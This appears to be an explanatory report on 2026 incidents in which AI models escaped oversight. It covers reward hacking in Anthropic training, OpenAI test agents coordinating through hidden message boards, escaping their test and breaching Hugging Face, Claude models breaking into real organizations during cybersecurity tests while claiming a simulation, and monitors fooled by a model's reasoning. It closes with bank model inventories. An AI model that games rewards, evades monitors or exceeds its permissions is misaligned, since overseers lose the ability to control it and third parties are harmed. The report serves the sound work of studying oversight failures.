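These checks could work well. In February 2026, staff saw that Mythos Preview, still in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding too many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments that had produced them.

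Anthropic had not measured how well its check before training worked. In a test, the monitoring during training reliably detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks. But a person had to rule on each environment that the automatic review flagged, and that step did not speed up when the company began producing environments faster than ever. By spring, faults were appearing faster than staff could filter them out or fix them.

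In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. Its monitoring and quality teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Rewards and environments had to follow a common specification, with technical protections against exposing the chain of thought. Every repaired environment needed recertification before it could enter another training run.

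During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The faults included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities for reward hacking, so some of these environments may only have wasted computing power. But Anthropic has found that tasks a model can solve only by cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behavior, and a broken task can easily become one of them.

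To study the effects of flawed training environments, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to bypass restrictions and cause harm to score well. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far. Production training mixes flawed environments with many sound ones, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its likely size.

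*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for those models, points out that the deliberately spoiled model still passed the company's automated alignment assessment, with a slightly better overall score than before. If that is typical, a company cannot rely on tests of the finished model to catch what its environment review missed.

### A freeze or continuous review

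The freeze held up everyone's new work for a month, including that of people whose environments had no faults. Anthropic does not estimate how much work this delayed. The freeze helped the company find faults in a tenth of its environments and gave it time to rebuild software that would have been hard to replace while people kept adding to it. More people also checked for faults, because owners who could not release new environments had a reason to test their old ones.

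Some faults still got through. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Hospital staff make the same mistake when they hear hundreds of false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should help if reviewers were careless but will slow them down if they were short of time. Other flawed environments never set off a flag. Chains of thought also leaked in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the estimates are by model, not by date, so they do not show how much of the leakage came after the freeze.

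In the summer, after incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had to stop again and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some were still waiting for human review at the end of August.

The largest gap appeared later, in computer-use environments. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic audited all of them and found that about half rewarded some form of hacking or left an opening for it. The company removed those environments until it could fix them. Older models had been unable to find these openings, and Anthropic had not checked again with newer ones. Certifying an environment once is not enough, because one that is safe for one model may be open to the next. The same commentary reports a more encouraging result for training as a whole. Mythos 5.1 attempted reward hacking at a rate of about 20%, but earned a reward for it only 0.06% of the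 time.

A freeze also has a lasting effect only if it changes the rates of building and checking. Suppose a company builds 100 environments a day and can check 80. After 100 working days, 2,000 are waiting. A freeze of 25 working days would clear the backlog, but if the company then resumed at the same rates, 2,000 would be waiting again after another 100 working days. Anthropic's new specification and review process could prevent this by making environments quicker to check or less likely to be faulty.

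Re-testing environments for each new model adds much more work. If the company in this example already has 8,000 environments and trains a new model every 40 working days, it has to repeat 200 checks a day on top of the 100 for new environments. That is too many to do by hand, but automatic tests could cover all 300. If the tests flagged 10%, reviewers would have 30 cases a day to judge. At 20 minutes each, that is 10 hours of work, which two people could manage.

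Continuous review is therefore the better way to find faults that appear as models improve, but a freeze is justified when the review system itself needs rebuilding, and Anthropic needed both. It could also test its reviewers with planted faults, as in its experiment on permission requests. To do this, it could add a few of the 80 environments it knows to be faulty to the review queue and keep them out of real training runs.

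## Warnings that did not reach the people in charge: OpenAI in summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got past the restrictions on the test, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had noticed related activity three times before the break-in, the first time more than six weeks earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that in early July the significance of agents communicating with one another was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

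### Who knew what, and when

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its public models, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. The technical report gives these dates:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
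|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4 to 5 | Agents' activity brought down a shared internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and began repairs |
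| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed | |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| July 16 to 17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool raised another alert | Responders investigated and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face |

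The public learned about the earlier warnings even later. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the statement did not mention the sightings in May and June.

### The sighting in late May

OpenAI does not say which team saw the agents in May, how it interpreted their behavior or whom it told. The leaders handling the July outage did not know what the team had seen, so the most likely failure is the third of the four kinds, in which someone sees a problem and does not pass it on. But the team may have told somebody who did nothing, or may have thought this was just another model cheating on a task. Cheating is common in training, and a team that finds a case can fix its own experiment and move on.

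A warning is also harder to recognize when odd behavior is routine. In a September letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

Other people at OpenAI may have known about similar behavior by June. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a little-used programming wiki. The agents had been swapping tips there for about two months, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to the company, so the researchers concluded that its employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. If the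 researchers are right, one group at OpenAI stopped agents from coordinating on the wiki around the time another group let a test with the same problem continue.

### The alert on June 27

The responders on June 27 got most of the facts right. They traced the alert to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

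The responders were in a difficult position because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. The alert did come from the test, but that did not show whether the test was still contained. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had taken control of the shared service the day before, and they kept using it until July 4.

This miss combines three of the four failures. The responders looked but did not recognize how serious the activity was, and they advised against stopping a test that they had good reason to question. Their findings also did not reach the people who needed them. This is the clearest failure of escalation in the incident, because the company's own on-call staff had identified the message board, yet eight days later the leaders in charge of the outage response did not know about it.

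### The repair in early July

After the outage, responders quickly took the damaged service offline, withdrew the agents' access, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board. By July 8, a day after testing resumed, agents had set up a new board and were back on the internet.

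The responders had fixed the software, but the models still tended to look for ways around it. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and that this behavior had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident. A security engineer who sees one break-in will reasonably look for the flaw that allowed it. Someone who also knew what happened in May and June would have seen agents cross the same boundaries three times in six weeks, which suggests that the models are part of the problem.

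The leaders acted on what they knew in July, so their mistake mostly resulted from the earlier failures to pass information on. They had a description of the current damage but lacked the history, which a patient summary in I-PASS, the hospital handoff method, would have included. OpenAI says that incidents like this do not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security, and that responding to them can require several kinds of specialist.

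### Testing without a monitor

Nobody at OpenAI saw the agents' messages between July 8 and the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to read them all, but even a small sample would have revealed that the agents were not working alone.

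OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. This was a failure of the first kind, in which nobody looks, and it followed from OpenAI's choice to put its monitors where it thought the risk was highest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding from March that its monitor of coding agents consistently outperformed employees' own reports. The tests where the agents had the fewest safeguards therefore lacked a tool that was better than OpenAI's staff at noticing problems.

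At least two employees had reportedly warned top executives about this gap months earlier, saying that new models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could launch on time, and according to the employees, no extra security followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the *New York Times* investigation that reported this, based partly on internal emails. If this account is accurate, it is the fourth kind of failure, and the only one in this case where the warning clearly reached top executives. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

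OpenAI had another chance to connect its agents to the break-in when Hugging Face announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. To suspect its own agents, someone at OpenAI would have had to know about both the announcement and the earlier escapes. OpenAI discovered the connection after an alert about a separate attack by agents on company systems that had played no part in the break-in. Without that attack, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face, whose investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server.

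### How much of this is hindsight

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter summary published the same day says they "should have". "Could have" seems fair for late May, when one team had seen a few strange cases, but "should have" fits early July better, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service.

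The June 27 decision to let the cybersecurity test continue after an alert is harder to judge. The on-call staff did not know, as readers now do, that this alert mattered, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts were harmless. If dozens of tests had set off alerts that summer without causing harm, the decision was understandable, though it turned out badly.

However, staff do not have to predict a break-in to justify a pause. If a pause costs C, and a serious incident would cost L and has probability p, pausing is worthwhile when

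p × L > C, or p > C / L

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Suppose that stopping one test for a day loses as much work as one day of that pause. If stopping the test would prevent such an incident, it is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 1 in 14, or about 7%. Stopping a single test surely loses much less. If it loses a hundredth as much, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,400, and counting the harm to Hugging Face would lower it further. The on-call staff could not have known the size of these losses in June, but anyone writing the rules now can take them into account.

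### What the outside investigators did not examine

METR and Redwood Research reached no conclusion about how OpenAI had responded. Their three investigators spent six days at the company and studied how the agents behaved, mostly between July 7 and 13. The agreed scope left out the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The June 27 alert fell within the dates OpenAI had set, but the investigation did not cover how staff handled it. Most of what is known about who saw which warnings therefore comes from OpenAI and journalists' sources.

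The investigators praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more than a thousand full transcripts. They also disclosed that, while editing, they had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stood by their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. This dependence is a weakness, but it doesn't make the investigators' findings about the agents wrong.

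The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". METR has since urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major AI developers. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests for similar cases.

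### OpenAI's new alerts and incident response

OpenAI's plan of action brings incident response under one protocol, with four parts:

- A list of triggers says which behavior staff must escalate, and how urgently. Unauthorized coordination between agents is on it, so an observer like the team in May would no longer have to decide whether it was important enough to report.
- A common procedure covers reports from employees as well as automatic alerts.
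- The protocol names the teams that must take part, including both safety and security staff.
- It also says who may pause or end a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The last two parts address the failures of June and July most directly. On June 27, on-call staff "advised" that the test could continue, and it is unclear who decided this. On July 7, testing resumed before the people in charge of the response understood what the agents had been doing.

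OpenAI also needs to be able to stop tests once it decides to. It began shutting down the ExploitGym tests soon after the July 19 alert, and by July 23 staff had reported that every job using the main model's family had been shut down. On July 29 they found another version from that family still in light use. The company is building a tool to find and halt tests by type across all its systems.

OpenAI will monitor much more than before. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automatic investigators, so only a small part of the activity reaches a person. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in. It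 estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is still working on software to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

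If the company meets both targets, a dangerous run can continue for about an hour after the monitor flags a problem. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took several hours to extend their access from one Hugging Face machine to whole groups of machines. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company expanded the system after the incident, so detecting that same incident is an easy test. Even then, the page could have come weeks after people first saw the agents misbehave. An earlier alert helps only if the people who receive it act differently from the staff on June 27.

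Employees also have to be willing to report what they see. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for safety reports in September. But unnamed employees had told Reuters that executives pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully answer an allegation about executives.

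Around October 1, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In a letter quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they say that talk about the firings has left colleagues "afraid to speak". One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact and says OpenAI told him he was fired because of his communication with METR. OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on handling information, and has not connected the firings with METR or the incident. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Colleagues who don't know the reason may still decide that raising a concern is risky, in which case a better reporting form will make little difference.

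### What an automatic pause would change

An automatic pause is clearly the better default for tests of dangerous abilities. Without one, a test continues until somebody stops it, so the agents can carry on while an alert goes unread. If the test pauses automatically, the company loses some work when nobody reads the alert.

It would not have fired on June 27, because staff answered the alert. OpenAI's new standard of proof is more relevant to that case. The responders could not have shown that the alert was false, since the agents were doing what the tool had detected, but they might have cleared it as normal behavior for a hacking test. The new rule would have stopped the test only if the alert had been serious enough for the rule to apply, and if an alert about expected behavior did not count as false.

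Much of the attention problem therefore moves to whoever clears the alerts. Suppose that one responder takes 20 minutes on average to resolve an alert, and that any alert still open after 30 minutes pauses a run. In the simple model of a reviewer's queue, with μ alerts resolved per hour when the responder is busy and λ arriving per hour, the share still open after t hours is

share still open = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

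For this responder, μ is 3 and t is 0.5, which gives:

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the responder is busy | Share of alerts that pause a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 47% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 86% |

The lowest rate is about seven alerts a day, close to the rate of moderate alerts from OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents. Even at that rate, about a quarter of alerts pause a run, mostly because some take more than half an hour to investigate. At the highest rate, nearly every alert pauses a run. If most alerts are false, most of these pauses interrupt harmless work, and the researchers who lose that work will complain.

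A busy responder can avoid most of the complaints by spending less time on each alert. Cutting that time from 20 minutes to 10 lowers the share of alerts that pause a run from 86% to 19% at the highest rate. The figures would look like an improvement even if the responder had started to dismiss real warnings. The company could also make the monitor less sensitive, but then whoever sets its threshold would be making the decision.

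A better solution is to have enough responders that they are idle much of the day, and to prevent the people running a test from clearing its alerts alone. Responders should also record why they cleared an alert, so that others can check a sample of their decisions. The company could let on-call staff clear the first alert from a given test but send the second to a more senior person, with the record of the first. The June 27 alert and the July outage both involved ExploitGym, so under this rule the leaders would have learned about the message board before they let testing resume. They would still not have heard about the May sighting unless the team that saw it had filed a report.

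## Searching millions of transcripts after the fact: Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, during tests that should have had no connection to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest to April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January.

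### An open connection that neither company knew about

The tests came from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run cybersecurity evaluations. In each test, Claude had to find secret information hidden in the systems of a fictional company. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, Claude did have access. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look. In seven runs, it broke into the systems of real organizations, in one case reaching a database of real users' records.

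Neither company noticed the earliest of the first three cases for at least 12 weeks, or the January case for at least six months. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations affected in the first three cases, and neither had detected anything. In one case, a public website's automatic security system took about an hour or less to remove something Claude had posted, but Anthropic learned of it only from its own search. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), reports that an outsider correctly identified the posted item, apparently in early August. The traces were public, but people had little reason to connect them with Anthropic until the company described the incident.

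This was mainly a case of nobody looking, the first of the four ways oversight can fail. In the spring, Anthropic had made security a company-wide priority and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most, software reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

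Neither company knew the connection was open, so somebody would have had to test it to find the mistake. If Irregular had repeated the plan back, as in I-PASS, each company would probably have confirmed the other's mistake. Repeating the plan might have worked if Irregular had known the connection was open and thought that Anthropic wanted it that way.

Claude's repeated attempts to end the January run were also a clear sign that something was wrong. Its intended target had become unreachable, so it could not complete the task. It tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped the command from working, and Claude tried seven more times. A rule that alerted someone after the second attempt would have caught this without any model having to interpret the transcript. There was time to act on such an alert, since each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours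 of active work.

### Why a random sample would not have been enough

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search grew after July:

| Search | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From July 23 | 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | A set that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run from January |
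| August to September | About 481 million, including training and tests unrelated to security | The same four, and nothing else as serious |

The July search found one harmful run for about every 23,500 it covered. If someone reads n runs chosen at random out of N, each harmful run has a chance of 1 − n/N of being left out. With k harmful runs, the chance of missing all of them is approximately

chance of missing all = (1 − n/N)ᵏ

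Four of the six runs involved the same organization, so finding one run could still leave two incidents undiscovered. These are the chances for samples of different sizes:

| Runs read, out of 141,006 | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | Almost zero |
| 14,000 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 137,500 | Almost 100% | 95% |

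Reading a hundred random transcripts would probably have revealed the chain-of-thought leak in Mythos Preview's training, because it affected several percent of episodes. The problem in the cybersecurity tests was so much rarer that a person would have to read nearly every transcript to find it. Even at five minutes each, reading 141,006 transcripts would take nearly six working years of 2,000 hours.

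A sample works much better if the reviewer looks for the open connection instead of the break-in, because the connection could be open in many runs in which Claude never touched a real organization. If it was open in a hypothetical 1% of the 141,006 runs, checking about 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing the connection once in each environment before the first run would have been better still, because it would have prevented the harm instead of uncovering it months later.

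Five minutes is also far too short to read transcripts like these. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely contains about 2,000 actions. At ten seconds per action, a person would need nearly six hours to read them all and would get through only 30 in five minutes. Claude spent the first 1,800 or so on its intended target, so someone who read the first 30 would have seen nothing wrong. A random sample of 30 from the whole run would include at least one action from the attack about 90% of the time, but the reader would still have to recognize it.

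### What the automatic searches can show

The July search missed some transcripts because Anthropic, wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The figure of 141,006 counts only the transcripts the search covered, not all the relevant ones that existed. Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling material for METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's break-in. The outside investigation was therefore useful before the investigators had reached any conclusions, because Anthropic had to work out what material it had.

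Anthropic's next search was much broader. Software first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 380 working years to read them all. Because a manual review of that size was impractical, the alternative to an automatic search was a much smaller one.

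The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it catches most incidents. A search that misses a fifth of incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time, and one that misses half would do so about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. A stronger test would be to hide fake incidents of various kinds among the transcripts. If Anthropic hid 59 and the search found them all, it could be 95% confident that the search misses fewer than 5% of incidents like them.

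Automatic reading also leaves work for people. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, staff would have 9,200 false alarms to check, which would take more than four working years at an hour each. A company can reduce this number by making Claude flag fewer transcripts, but Claude will then miss more real cases.

The search also checked only whether a model had reached the internet and done serious harm there. It could miss a model that damaged something inside its test environment, because the first stage selected transcripts for signs of internet access. Somebody still has to decide what to search for, and Anthropic got the idea for this search from a competitor's accident.

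### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One involved Mythos 5, one Opus 4.7, and one a research model used only inside the company.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking | Caught | Caught | Caught |
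| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Missed, flagging about 1% of actions | Caught, flagging about 50% | Caught, but only because the model described the harm |

The customer filters would be less useful in practice than they look in the table. They flagged the test instructions, before Claude had done anything, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. A filter that flags every hacking test cannot identify the one that has gone wrong, so Anthropic leaves these filters off during such tests. OpenAI's staff faced a similar difficulty with the June 27 alert. Anthropic built the live monitor after discovering the first three incidents, so detecting them was an easy test.

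Anthropic developed its offline monitor to catch sabotage and extreme recklessness, but the monitor missed the incident that worries the company most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim and classified the activity as allowed. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

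Reading the chain of thought helps a monitor when a model writes down its plan to cheat, but Mythos 5 wrote an innocent explanation instead. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not solve the problem, because the monitor flagged the research model's incident only when that model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and acting on either result would have caught all three incidents, but it would also roughly double the cost and produce more false alarms.

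A related experiment suggests that knowing the earlier context can make a reader misjudge evidence. Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received during its run and showed them, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, once it had adopted another explanation, Mythos 5 clearly recognized such evidence only about 1% of the time, in three cases.

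### People believed it too

Anthropic's staff made much the same mistake as the monitor. In July the company wrote that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on "what Claude said it believed".

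Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which researchers went back to a point in a transcript, changed something and let the model continue. When they added clearer evidence of a real target just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from continuing by the same route. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased and its behavior as reckless, though it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

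Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It knew its target was real but assumed it had permission. In replays, it said it was authorized 75% of the time. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. A monitor that checked only whether the model understood its surroundings would have found little wrong.

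The replays also weakened the most encouraging part of the July account. The research model had stopped after it identified its target as real, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic about newer models. But when the researchers replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5% or 6% of attempts, so the original result was probably luck. Anthropic had warned in July against drawing conclusions from three incidents, and the replays show that a single transcript can mislead even a reader who understands it correctly.

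If the models were only misinformed, closing the connection would fix most of the problem. If they tend to explain away evidence, they may do so in other settings, and anyone who relies on their reasoning to judge them needs a second source of evidence.

Anthropic attributes both the incomplete search and the overconfident explanation to its wish to disclose quickly. Publishing within a week was still right, because it let the affected organizations start repairs and other companies search their own tests, but Anthropic should not have offered a firm explanation so early. People can also keep repeating a first explanation after it has been corrected. The day after Anthropic revised its account, Stan (2026) still told readers in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that "the model believed it".

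The investigation also uncovered an earlier decision that Anthropic now regrets. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with training environments that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and one without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on tests of behavior, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the people deciding had clear evidence that users would like the model and only weak evidence of a problem. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the environments probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

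### New rules for outside partners

After the July discovery, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It has since resumed both. It now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Tests run in isolation, without internet access by default, and someone confirms this before every evaluation begins.
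- Before a test, the partner checks under close supervision whether the model can get out.
- The partner confirms that the model can actually complete the task, because a model facing an impossible one tends to look for other routes.
- The instructions state which systems and actions are allowed, and give orders such as "do not access the internet" instead of claims such as "you have no internet access".
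- A monitor that knows these limits watches the test as it runs, alerts a person if the model exceeds them, and ends the run.

The first rule is the most valuable, since confirming the isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it can't cover every test, because some need a connection. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it access. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic has since judged the model's behavior in that test severe. For tests like that, the monitor and the power to stop the run matter more.

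Written limits may be less reliable than they look. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps since reading it. The attack was already under way in these replays, so an instruction at the beginning might work better by preventing the model from starting. But some of these runs last about 2,000 actions, so a single sentence at the top should not be the main safeguard.

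Someone also needs to check that partners follow the rules. Anthropic lists several opportunities that it and Irregular had to notice the open connection, including reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly. When two organizations can both check something, each may assume the other has. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. The simplest would be for Anthropic to run its own connection test from inside the partner's environment and refuse to start until the test passes, so that it doesn't have to trust the partner's paperwork.

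### METR's investigation

In September Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. This scope is broader than the one METR had at OpenAI. The initial term is eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. In October Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems that employees have, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

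METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early December 2026. In October it published a separate review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, under older and more restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from the internal version of that report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Until METR reports on the incidents, almost all the public information about how two companies overlooked an open connection for months comes from one of them.

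METR also searched the transcripts of its own evaluations. It reported on August 31 that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents breaking into outside systems (METR, 2026). Like Anthropic's first search, the scan could cover only the transcripts METR knew to include.

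## Keeping a list of every model: bank inventories and AI registries

A company can search, test or shut down only the systems it knows it has. Anthropic missed some of its test records when it first searched them, and OpenAI missed a model that was still in use when it shut down its tests in July. A model registry is a maintained list of every model in use or development, with its version, owner, purpose, tests and approval status, and it should prevent such omissions. Banks have kept these lists, which they call model inventories, for longer than AI companies have.

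### What US regulators asked of banks

Banks use the word "model" for formulas and statistical methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2011), known as SR 11-7, set out how banks should control the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, uses nearly the same text in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) for the banks it supervises.

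The guidance asks a bank to keep information on every model in use, under development for use, or recently retired. Each line of business may keep its own list, but one specific party should keep a list for the whole firm. For each model, the inventory should cover:

- its purpose, its actual or expected use, and any restrictions;
- its inputs and outputs, including any other models it relies on;
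- whether it is working properly, when staff last updated it, and any exceptions to the bank's policy;
- the people responsible for developing and validating it;
- the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid.

A bank should keep retired models on the list because it may need to bring one back, as JPMorgan did in 2012. If a variation of a model needs its own validation, the bank should also list that variation separately and include a reference to the other versions.

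Validation means checking that a model works as intended, and the guidance says people independent of the model's development should do it. It calls their work "effective challenge" and says it depends on reviewers having the incentive to look for faults, the competence to find them, and enough influence to get them fixed. Internal auditors should then check whether the inventory is accurate and complete, because a validator can examine only the models on the list.

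The guidance also covers cases where a bank needs to use a model before validation is finished. Control staff may allow this temporarily, but with deadlines for the remaining work and limits on the model's use.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls an inventory "common industry practice" and says only that it should hold enough information to understand the risks. It no longer lists the fields an inventory should include, mentions retired models or assigns anyone to keep the firm-wide list. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize banks for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

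Some of this is sensible, since a full record for a minor model takes time that staff could spend on an important one. But appointing one person to keep the whole list takes little time, and the new guidance gives no good reason for dropping this recommendation.

The revision also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, the fastest-spreading models, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. For now, they are not covered by the rules with the longest record of making companies list their models. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the regulators plan to request information about both technologies.

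### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades, and the press nicknamed one of the office's London traders the London Whale. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the office adopted a new model to measure the risk of these trades.

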